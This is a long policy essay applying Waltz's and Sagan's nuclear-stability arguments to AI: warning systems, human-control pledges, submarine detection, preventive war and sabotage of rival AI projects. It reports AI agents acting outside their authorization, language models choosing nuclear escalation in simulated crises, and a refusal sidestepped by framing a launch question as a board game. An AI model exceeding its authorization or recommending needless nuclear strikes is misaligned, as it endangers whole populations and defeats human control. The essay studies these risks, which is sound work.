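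AI agents add a risk that Sagan's cases do not include, because an agent can pursue something other than its assigned task, while a backup sensor can only malfunction. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts several occasions in 2026 when AI agents acted outside their authorization. None of these were nuclear systems, but the incidents are a reason to doubt that a written rule is enough to keep an agent away from command functions. Shanahan points out that enforcing a list of things an agent must never do is much harder than giving it a particular task.

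### Promises of human control

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed in a non-binding statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader commitment at the United Nations in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, although they did not mention AI. Shanahan notes that the State Department put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI, but that the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

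In the defence authorization act for 2025, the US Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action. The statement focuses on carrying out orders rather than on the warning and advice that lead to them. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told senators that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" while remaining subordinate to human authority.

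India took a similar position at the United Nations on 19 October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Its delegate said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and acknowledged that AI in command systems "raises real questions". Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear state supported a General Assembly resolution of December 2025 calling for exclusive human control, because they considered its language too vague. The article also cites a South China Morning Post report that Russia, China and the United States were discussing an agreement on human control around the Shenzhen summit in November 2026.

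On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on the risks and benefits of AI, together with a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China confirmed both the next day but called the forum an AI dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

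A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump's remark after the Shenzhen summit that guardrails for AI are good did not settle either question. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said in the same report that an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. A call would be useful if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network and Chinese officers mistook it for the start of a first strike. But they would have to believe the American explanation, and the United States would have a strong reason to give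 the same explanation during a real attack.

### What a promise of human control leaves out

A government can keep a promise of human control and still make a catastrophic mistake. Suppose an AI system reports an attack, another confirms it, and a third gives the president three options with four minutes to choose. The president makes the decision, but unlike Petrov, he may have no independent reason to doubt the warning and no time to look for one. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because nuclear states have no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding one another to account.

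The promise also allows leaders to delegate the decision to other humans, such as Saddam's officers or the crew in the Perimeter bunker. It does not cover a bomber crash or a faulty alarm, because nobody has decided to use a nuclear weapon in either case. If the SAC officers at Malmstrom had fired their missiles without permission, they would still have kept to the promise, because humans would have made the decision.

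Verification is also difficult, because states can count each other's missile silos by satellite but can't see whether software or an officer makes the decision inside a command post. Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI, backed by independent audits. He also suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. States could build such barriers without revealing all their software. For instance, they could let information pass only one way, from analytical systems to the command post, so that no AI system could send an order back, and require two people to turn mechanical keys. These measures would make an unauthorized launch by a machine much less likely, but people could still turn the keys because of a false warning.

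The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear state to review its own safeguards with AI in mind. Such reviews are more likely to happen than an inspection treaty because a state can conduct one alone and without revealing its secrets. Sagan would expect the results to depend on who conducts them. A command that reviews itself has the same reasons SAC had to overlook problems, so the reviewers would need access to secret plans and enough independence to report unwelcome findings.

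Kimball also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would reduce the danger from every kind of false alarm, with or without AI. If leaders had decided to wait until nuclear weapons exploded on their territory, neither the Tampa tape nor the sunlight in 1983 could have led to a launch. A state can adopt this policy if it believes its submarines are safe, but if it expects AI to find them within a few years, it will have much more trouble giving up the option to launch before confirming an attack.

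## Whether the nuclear calculation stays simple

A government that waits out a doubtful warning is relying on its judgement that its rival could not disarm it. Waltz thought leaders could make that judgement easily. His fourth condition is that anyone in charge of a nuclear state can see the consequences of an attack and fears them.

### Counting instead of comparing

Conventional wars are hard to predict, and Waltz thought many would never have started if both sides had foreseen the outcome. He quotes the sociologist Georg Simmel, who observed that rivals would be most likely to avoid a fight if they knew exactly how strong each side was, but that often they can learn this only by fighting. In a nuclear world leaders can manage without such exact knowledge. A leader only needs to ask how many warheads his rival could deliver, because each could severely damage at least one city. If his staff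 say 50 and the true number is 25 or 100, his decision should be the same.

New missiles do not change this calculation, which is why Waltz saw no nuclear equivalent of the *Dreadnought*. The political scientist William T. R. Fox had already written that with nuclear weapons, "arguments based on relative advantage lose their point". President Giscard d'Estaing similarly said that France set its forces at the level needed for a credible deterrent, regardless of how the strategic situation developed elsewhere.

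Waltz's claim holds only while no state can launch a disarming strike with high confidence. He accepted that states must compare forces built to destroy other forces. Missile submarines don't fight each other, but they have to stay hidden from whatever is searching for them, and a good enough sensor could make them as obsolete as the *Dreadnought* made older battleships.

If AI improves the search for submarines, a leader who wants to know how many of his warheads would survive has to judge how well his rival's software interprets sonar recordings and whether his own decoys fool it, which means comparing two research programmes. Errors in his estimate may still not matter. He can stop worrying if somewhere between 25 and 100 warheads would survive, but not if the range is 0 to 100.

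### An advantage that satellites cannot photograph

In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Satellite photographs largely settled the question in 1961 by showing that the Soviet Union had only a few. An AI gap would be much harder to settle with photographs. A satellite can photograph a data centre and its power supply, which gives a rough idea of how much computing a state has. But the same data centre could run a shopping assistant or a system that searches for submarines, and the trained system is a set of files, which a satellite cannot photograph.

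Private companies may also own much of the relevant ability. Their published test scores cover only the models they have chosen to release, so a rival has to guess what they have kept back and how quickly an armed force could put it to use. Even the released models are an uncertain guide. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the base model they tested. A military version trained on secret sonar recordings could be far better than the public one, or could hardly work at all, and the government that owns it might not be sure which until it had tried the system at sea.

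Estimates of AI also go out of date sooner than estimates of missiles, because a silo takes years to build and a lead in AI may last only months. If an intelligence agency needs half a year to collect and check its evidence, its report may describe a lead that has already disappeared.

A state that wanted to reassure its rival would have trouble proving that it cannot find the rival's submarines. If it can find them, it will keep quiet, as the Americans did about tapping the Soviet cable in the Sea of Okhotsk. A government can show off a new missile without making it less useful, but a detection method may lose its value once the other side learns of it. The rival therefore cannot tell from silence whether its submarines are safe, and it may come to doubt its own deterrent without any evidence that something is wrong.

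### Doubt that restrains and doubt that frightens

Waltz wrote that "uncertainty deters", which is true of a state that is considering an attack for gain. Suppose one state keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and both it and a rival believe there is a 5 per cent chance that a new AI system could reveal the entire fleet. The rival should not attack, because there is a 95 per cent chance that the search will fail and leave it open to retaliation. But the defender still has to consider the 5 per cent chance that it has lost its deterrent.

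The defender could relax if it knew that its rival was equally unsure, but only the rival has seen how its system performs. If the system works, the rival may already be confident in it, so a cautious defender has to plan for that case. It might send more submarines to sea, scatter its missile trucks and prepare to launch on warning. These steps would make its weapons harder to destroy, but they could also look like preparations for an attack.

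A short formula shows why this matters. Let L1 be the damage a state expects if it strikes first, L2 the damage it expects if its rival strikes first, and q the probability that the rival will strike. Suppose peace costs nothing. Waiting then has an expected cost of q × L2, and striking first costs L1, so striking first looks better when

L1 < q × L2

or, put another way, when q is greater than L1/L2. The table sets L2 at 1,000 and also asks whether an attack would pay for a state that is not afraid and only wants a gain worth 1.

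| Expected damage after striking first (L1) | Does attacking for a gain of 1 pay? | Fear of attack (q) above which striking first looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | No | 50% |
| 100 | No | 10% |
| 10 | No | 1% |
| 1 | About break-even | 0.1% |

If AI helps a state cut L1 from 100 to 10, the state is still far from being able to carry out a safe disarming strike. It would expect to lose ten times what it could gain, so a calm leader would never attack. But striking first now looks like the lesser evil once a leader sees a 1 per cent chance of being attacked, down from 10 per cent. Stability in a crisis can therefore decline long before any state can disarm another.

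The fear can also spread from one side to the other. Suppose that, in a crisis, each government thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that the other will strike. If each needs that chance to reach 10 per cent before it has a reason to strike, both wait. If better AI then cuts one side's L1 to 10, that side has a reason to strike at 3 per cent. The other side, whose AI has not improved, still needs 10 per cent. But it can work out that its rival now has a reason to strike, and it may raise its estimate of q to 20 per cent, which gives it a reason to strike too. This second step can happen even if the rival's AI does not work, as long as the weaker side believes that it does.

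The rule leaves out several considerations that favour waiting. A frightened leader has other choices, such as telephoning his rival or moving his government to a bunker. Many people would also rather gamble on peace than bring certain destruction on their own country. Waltz adds that a leader who strikes first can expect condemnation from his own people and from history. L2 might fall as well as L1, perhaps from 1,000 to 200 if the rival would use a few small, accurate warheads against missiles alone. With L1 at 100, the critical q would then rise to 50 per cent. The percentages in the table are therefore probably too low for most leaders, but a lower L1 would still reduce the fear needed to prompt a first strike.

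### Three nuclear powers and two AI powers

Waltz favored a bipolar world partly because he thought two great powers could assess each other more easily than several could. China's build-up is now adding a third large nuclear force.

How much a third nuclear power complicates matters depends on what each state wants its weapons to do. Suppose the United States, Russia and China each want 100 warheads to survive an attack. The same 100 can deter both rivals, since neither would want to receive them, although a force that must survive a joint attack may need to be larger. Now suppose each wants as many warheads as its two rivals combined. If the three arsenals are A, B and C, this requires

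A = B + C, B = A + C and C = A + B.

Two states can both be content with parity, but if three states each insist on matching the other two combined, at least one will always have reason to build more. If their arsenals are A, B and C, they need A = B + C, B = A + C and C = A + B. Adding these equations gives A + B + C = 2(A + B + C), which is possible only if nobody has any weapons. Counterforce creates similar pressure, because a state that wants to be able to destroy two rivals' silos needs more warheads whenever either rival builds another silo.

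Waltz expected additional nuclear powers to make an attacker more cautious. Soviet leaders planning a move in Europe had to think about British, French and Chinese weapons as well as American ones, and he thought such worries "complicate calculations and strengthen deterrence". The same reasoning applies to a first strike today. If the United States used a large part of its arsenal on China, it would face Russia with what was left, and the strike would have done nothing to stop Russia.

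But a third power makes it harder to tell who has done what. If someone broke into the American command system during a crisis, officials in Washington would have to decide whether the intruder was Russian, Chinese or somebody imitating one of them. Waltz imagined a similar case on a smaller scale, in which Libya is blamed for another state's anonymous attack. He used it to show why a weak nuclear state would be careful, but it also shows how a state could suffer retaliation for something it had not done.

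AI power seems to be spread across fewer states than nuclear weapons are. All eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested came from American or Chinese developers. Touchent (2026) tested nine in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, and all were American or Chinese except one, which was French. This is a crude measure, because researchers choose models partly for ease of use and the samples leave out secret military systems. It still suggests that the two leading AI powers are not the same two states as the leading nuclear powers.

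This mismatch could matter most to Russia. It has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but if it falls far behind in AI, it may have no good way to find out what an advanced system could do to that arsenal. China has far fewer warheads, but it could build its own version of an American detection system and try it on Chinese submarines. Good AI therefore helps a state judge its own safety, even if the state never uses it to look for anyone else's weapons. If both leading AI powers can run such tests, the nuclear calculation between them might regain much of its old simplicity, while states without advanced AI would have to guess.

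As Waltz argued, allies cannot usefully combine their nuclear forces, but they can share software. A government with an AI system for finding mobile launchers could give an ally a copy overnight, though the ally would still need sensors and missiles. Pakistan, for example, would then have to estimate both what India could do alone and whether the United States would help India. Waltz thought bipolarity had made such guesses about other states' allies unnecessary.

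### Leaders who fear catastrophe

Even a simple calculation restrains only a leader who cares about the answer. Waltz says nuclear peace depends on rulers' "aversion to running catastrophic risks". He does not require the rationality that critics often say some rulers lack.

Waltz's examples are rulers whom many Westerners considered irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once it looked as though British troops might come. In July 1977 Muammar Gaddafi's Libya and Anwar Sadat's Egypt exchanged commando raids and air strikes, but both kept the fighting limited. Waltz cites the political scientist Shai Feldman, who thought such leaders held back because they were "sensitive to costs", without any intricate reasoning. These cases involved conventional threats to weak states, so they are only indirect evidence about nuclear war, but they do show that a ruler's wild speeches don't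 reliably show what he will risk.

Adolf Hitler is the hard case. Waltz believes that nuclear weapons would almost surely have deterred him between 1936 and 1939, when he was calculating realistically. In 1945, with defeat certain, Hitler might have fired anything he had. Waltz gives two reasons why a nuclear attack might still not have happened. First, nobody would press a nuclear state to the point of total defeat. Second, a ruler cannot make war alone, and his authority may vanish once everyone can see that he has lost. Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945, and no one responded.

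Waltz relies on the leader's fear and on that of the people who advise him and carry out his orders. He expected generals to be cautious about nuclear war because they dislike uncertainty. AI could weaken this second safeguard without changing the leader. A staff officer who drafts a plan for a nuclear strike knows that his family may die if it goes wrong. Software that drafts the plan has no family to lose, and a system that carries out orders automatically removes the chance that someone will quietly ignore a desperate one.

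### What AI models choose in simulated crises

Researchers have tested the advice such software might give by putting large language models, the systems behind chatbots, into imaginary crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, though the simulation included no nuclear options.

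In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear superpowers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The program occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side responsible learned that it was unintended.

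Tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for use against forces in the disputed area, were used in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

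GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. A government that had tested it only in open-ended crises would have badly underestimated how likely it was to use them under a deadline, which is one more reason to doubt that anybody can assess a rival's AI from a distance.

The models escalated well past the point where Waltz would expect leaders to stop, but Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Civilian deaths did not affect who won, and a strike on the last turn faced no retaliation because the game was over. Waltz's argument is about a world in which a nuclear attacker cannot expect to come out ahead, and these games do not show that the models would escalate under those conditions. Payne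 also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings firmly.

Jensen and colleagues used a different design and got much lower rates. Two international relations specialists wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and the team had each nuclear state in turn be the one responding. Eight models then chose whether to do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force or use nuclear force. The team asked every question five times. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

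Part of the difference comes from the number of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, somebody would use nuclear weapons in about 47 per cent of such games. An adviser that rarely recommends a nuclear strike could still be dangerous in a long crisis. The rest of the difference may come from Payne's scoring, or from each move in his games provoking the next.

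The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. All five answers to a question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and on 24 per cent of questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Differences in the two states' nuclear policies could justify that gap, but they don't explain why a model would answer the same question about the same state differently from one run to the next.

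Touchent removed the threat of retaliation altogether. Each model advised a nuclear-armed state called Alpha on the last move of a game against Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, that a launch would win immediately and that Beta could not strike back, but did not mention civilians. In one version, Alpha was far ahead and would win without launching. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched in all 30 English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

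When Touchent put the same question in Japanese, Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 40 per cent to zero. A follow-up test kept the question in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. In Japanese it often brought up the moral cost of killing millions of people, which the instructions had not. (Most of the models that nearly always launched did so in every language.)

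This is the most dangerous case under Waltz's theory, because there is no chance of retaliation and only conscience could stop the attacker. Touchent did not run a version with retaliation, so the experiment does not show that it would have restrained the models. Touchent also had to present the decision as a board game, because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike.

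None of these tests can show how a government would behave. The models had no cities to lose, and people take risks in games that they would never take in office. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, though he wonders whether human restraint only looks strong because no crisis has yet put enough pressure on it. The tests are better at showing what changes a model's advice. A deadline might be a good reason for the advice to change, but reasoning in a different language or being asked again is not, so changes from those causes are faults whether or not anything is at stake.

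A leader who feared nuclear war could still reject bad advice, and Waltz's condition would then hold. The more likely danger is that advice changes which options he considers ordinary. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could help make such threats seem normal.

### A first strike nobody can rehearse

Waltz asked how military advisers could promise that a disarming strike would fully succeed when the penalty for a slight error might be so heavy. A superhuman AI adviser might give a precise estimate, such as a 99.95 per cent chance that nothing would survive to retaliate. The leader would have to decide how much to trust that estimate.

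Testing could not establish that a disarming strike would work reliably. To show with 95 per cent confidence that something fails less than once in a thousand attempts, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a single failure, and nobody has ever carried out a disarming strike on a nuclear state. They could simulate 3,000 strikes on a computer, but if the simulation were wrong about where Russian submarines patrol, every run would repeat the error.

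If the leader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the adviser has overlooked something that would make the strike fail, that chance alone is ten times the illustrative deterrence threshold of 0.1 per cent. The adviser cannot remove this doubt by calculating more carefully, because the leader doubts the adviser's reliability.

A superhuman adviser might earn a leader's trust by predicting for years where submarines would surface and how foreign governments would negotiate. He could then reasonably prefer its judgement to his generals' on those subjects. But neither record would show whether a first strike would work, or what a rival's submarine commander would do after losing contact with his capital. A leader used to following the adviser might not notice that he was now asking it a different kind of question. Officers can similarly come to trust a warning system too much, though they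 at least see occasional false alarms.

A calm leader should therefore refuse, however good the AI is, but a frightened one needs much less convincing. Suppose a failed first strike would bring the same damage as being struck first, and a successful one would bring none. By the pre-emption rule, striking first looks better whenever the chance of failure is smaller than q. If the leader believes there is a 10 per cent chance that his rival is about to attack, striking first looks better once it is more than 90 per cent likely to work, so a 1 per cent doubt about the adviser is no longer enough to stop him.

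His estimate of q might also come from the same AI system. Suppose it mistook decoy trucks for the rival's real launchers. It might then report that the launchers were leaving their garrisons, as they would before an attack, and that it had found every one. The leader would hear that war was likely and that he could win it, and both conclusions would rest on the same mistake. A government could guard against this by having separate teams estimate the two figures from different evidence, but it would have to set up the teams before the crisis.

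## Preventive war when one side is pulling ahead

A leader who expects his rival to be far stronger in three years may conclude that a war now would be less bad than a war later. Waltz's fifth condition is that states avoid preventive war while the balance of power is shifting. He was thinking of the years when one state has nuclear weapons and its rival is still building its first.

### Why Waltz thought preventive strikes rarely pay

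Waltz divided those years into an early and a late stage. In the early stage the rival plainly has no bomb, so an attacker need not fear nuclear retaliation. But bombing a reactor would not remove the rival's scientists or its government's motive, so the rival could start again. The attacker would then have to keep coming back or occupy the country, and Waltz thought either would be difficult and costly. In the late stage, outsiders can't tell whether the rival already has a few bombs, so an attacker could lose a city to retaliation. The absence of a test is little assurance that the rival has no bomb, because the Hiroshima bomb worked without a prior test of its design.

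All the nuclear states of 1981 had passed through both stages, and nobody had attacked any of them to stop their programmes. The United States could have struck the first Soviet facilities, and either superpower could have struck China's. Britain and France are weaker evidence, because an attack on them would have risked war with the United States. In 1960 Egypt's President Nasser threatened to attack Israel if he became sure it was building a bomb, but he never did.

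### Iraq in 1981 and Iran since 2025

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad. Waltz thought the strike had backfired because it made Arab states more determined to get the bomb and more secretive about it, and won Iraq some Arab support. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, vowed to strike as often as necessary, but Waltz expected each strike to be riskier than the last.

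Later research supports much of this. In 2011 the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the attack and began a secret one because of it. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but within ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. A defender of the strike can answer that the ten years were valuable. Waltz was right that a state can start again after such an attack, but not all do. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

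Iran is a larger test. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, after which international inspectors could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. The two countries attacked again in February 2026. The second attack fits Waltz's point that one strike is seldom enough. But he also expected the kind of uncertainty that surrounded the uranium to deter attackers, and it did not deter these two. It is too early to judge whether the attacks will end Iran's programme or drive it further underground.

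Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their nuclear facilities were attacked. Nobody has yet launched a preventive attack on the arsenal of a state known to have nuclear weapons.

### What the generals advised

Waltz did not think military leaders were more eager than civilians to use force in a crisis. Sagan accepts that this may be true of military interventions in general, but expects officers to be unusually attracted to preventive war. Many believe war will come sooner or later, so it seems sensible to fight before the enemy grows stronger. Attacking also lets them follow a prepared plan while the enemy must improvise. Their job is to defeat the enemy's forces, and they tend to leave governing a ruined country to the politicians.

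Sagan's main evidence comes from the United States in the years after the first Soviet bomb test. In September 1950 President Truman fired Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, for advocating preventive nuclear war to the press. Other generals continued to promote the idea in private. In August 1953 Nathan Twining, the head of the air force, wrote a memorandum, "The Coming National Crisis". He warned of a time when the Soviet Union could destroy the United States, whose survival would then depend on "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". If the country found that gamble unacceptable, he argued, it had to be ready for decisions that might mean general war.

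The Air War College's 1953–54 study *Project Control* went into more detail. It proposed that the United States take control of Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe and gave up its alliance with China. The plan met with enthusiasm when Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was briefed on it in July 1954, but State Department officials complained that it was simply another version of preventive war. That November, Radford told the National Security Council that the Chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union achieved "atomic plenty".

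President Eisenhower rejected preventive war. Sagan finds that Eisenhower had no clear moral objection, but doubted that war was inevitable and could not see what the United States would do with a victory. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers to imagine everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok without a government or communications, "just an area of starvation and disaster".

The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons when these officers made their case, so the prospect of some retaliation had not ended their interest in attacking. Waltz could reply, consistently with his reasoning, that they wanted to act before the Soviet Union could do great harm to American cities. But a document prepared for Truman in 1950 had warned that even after an American atomic attack, Soviet forces could dominate most or all of Eurasia. Radford took little account of America's allies when he guaranteed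 success.

The same disagreement arose over China in the early 1960s. The Joint Chiefs thought conventional bombing could destroy China's nuclear sites, but recommended considering nuclear weapons as well. Senior State Department officials expected China to remain weak and cautious even with a bomb. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations asked Moscow to join an attack or at least tolerate one, and when it refused, fear of Soviet retaliation helped end the idea. In 1969, five years after China got the bomb, Soviet bombers practised attacks on targets resembling Chinese nuclear facilities. The Politburo did not approve an attack, partly because of an American nuclear alert.

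Political leaders refused every time, as Waltz would predict. Sagan does not claim that the United States came close to attacking, but he worries about countries where officers hold more power, such as Pakistan, whose military-led government attacked India in 1965 to take Kashmir before India finished building up its forces. However, elected civilians ordered the strikes on Iraq and Iran, so civilian control is a less reliable safeguard than Sagan's American cases suggest. Each superpower's fear of how the other would react also helped protect China, and many new nuclear states would lack that protection.

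### When the threatened state already has the bomb

A large lead in AI could give both sides a reason to attack. The state falling behind can retaliate today, but it may expect its rival's AI to find its submarines or block its launch orders within a few years, so it might want to attack while it still has a deterrent. The leader might be able to disarm its rival only until the rival catches up, so it might want to attack before then. Burdette and Demelash consider both motives in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where they ask whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed human abilities across most tasks) or to deny them to a rival.

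In Waltz's early stage, the target had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so neither could attack the other's AI programme without risking nuclear retaliation. This should make an open attack much less likely than Israel's attack on Iraq was.

The transition to superhuman AI could end worse than the nuclear one, though. In 1954 the United States was about to become vulnerable to Soviet attack, but it would keep its ability to retaliate, so the two sides could deter each other if they got through the dangerous years. A state that falls far enough behind in AI might lose its ability to retaliate altogether, so waiting would not necessarily lead to a stable balance.

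A rough formula shows what kind of attack this fear might produce. Let V be the harm a state expects if its rival becomes dominant, r the probability of that happening if it does nothing, and s the fraction of that risk an attack would remove. If W is the expected cost of attacking, the attack looks worthwhile when

s × r × V > W.

Suppose the state considers domination as bad as nuclear war and puts both at 1,000. An attack that was certain to cause a nuclear war would never pay, because s and r cannot exceed 1. Now suppose r is 5 per cent and a covert cyberattack would remove a fifth of the risk. The benefit is 10, so the cyberattack looks worthwhile if its chance of leading to nuclear war is below 1 per cent, leaving its other costs aside. A frightened government is therefore more likely to try something limited, and perhaps misjudge the escalation, than to begin a nuclear war on purpose.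 (A government that considered domination worse than nuclear war might accept much larger risks.)

Waltz's point about rebuilding applies here too. If each act of sabotage delays the rival by a year and the attacker needs five years to catch up, it may have to attack five times. If each attack carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, the total risk is nearly 5 per cent.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see several reasons why states might hold back from preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction. An attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. Governments also seem unlikely to risk nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. But they think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they note that the United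 States risked nuclear war over Cuba. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

### Goldstein and Salib on losing the race

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that AGI's effect on nuclear deterrence will determine whether the first country to build it rules the world, as many people in the AI industry assume. That country cannot dictate to a nuclear-armed rival if deterrence holds. If AGI breaks deterrence, everyone is in danger no matter who builds it first, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

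Goldstein and Salib are unsure which will happen. Nuclear weapons rely on fairly old technology and are not themselves connected to networks that an AI system could attack, although the systems that carry launch orders might be. Goldstein and Salib warn against underestimating AI, but also against assuming it can do anything.

They describe alarming precautions. A country that feared AI-guided assassination drones might delegate launch authority, or build a more automatic version of Perimeter that fires unless someone regularly sends a coded message to stop it. A weaker state could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could stop, in the hope that the prospect of nuclear winter would frighten its enemy.

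Even if deterrence holds, a state that loses the AGI race could lose influence. Goldstein and Salib expect an AGI power to win proxy wars more easily, and a rival's nuclear weapons would not necessarily deter those wars, just as American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. If the United States lost the race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A state that understood this would have less reason to start a preventive war, because it would be fighting for influence rather than survival.

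### Sabotage as a substitute for war

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a different answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power will let a rival build an AI system that could dominate it, and they expect rivals to sabotage the project first. In their view, if every government knows this, none will try to build such a system. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and claim that it already exists by default.

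The attacks would increase in severity:

1. Spies read an AI company's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Hackers or bribed employees secretly spoil the training of a new model, or make its chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks damage data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles destroy the buildings.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

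Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states would rarely need missiles. They think a data centre is hard to protect, since one above ground cannot be defended against a hypersonic missile and one deep underground might take three to five times as long to build. To keep a limited attack from becoming a war, they want governments to explain in advance what they would do, put data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

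MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear state can retaliate after it has been attacked, but a state relying on MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, so it is threatening a small preventive attack.

A threat of sabotage also has to be far more likely to succeed than a nuclear threat. A 0.1 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation may be enough to deter, but a victim of sabotage loses only a project. Suppose the gain from dominance, G, would be ten times the loss from sabotage, L, which is what the project cost. The deterrence threshold, G/(G + L), is then 10/11, so sabotage must be about 91 per cent likely to succeed before the project stops being worthwhile. The threshold falls if the project might also cause a war or escape its makers' control, but then much of the deterrence comes from fear of those disasters.

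### Red lines, scattered computers and escalation

A government relying on MAIM has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND adds that no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. Kennedy had photographs of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but AI improves gradually. A government that waits for clear proof may therefore act too late, while one that acts on suspicion may attack a system that would never have threatened anyone.

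Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He made the same case earlier with Rehman and Mueller in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). His objection is strong against bombing but weaker against cyberattacks, since one piece of corrupted software could spoil a training run at many sites. Once training ends, however, the owner can copy the finished model to other data centres, so destroying half of them might still leave the rival with working copies of the same dangerous system.

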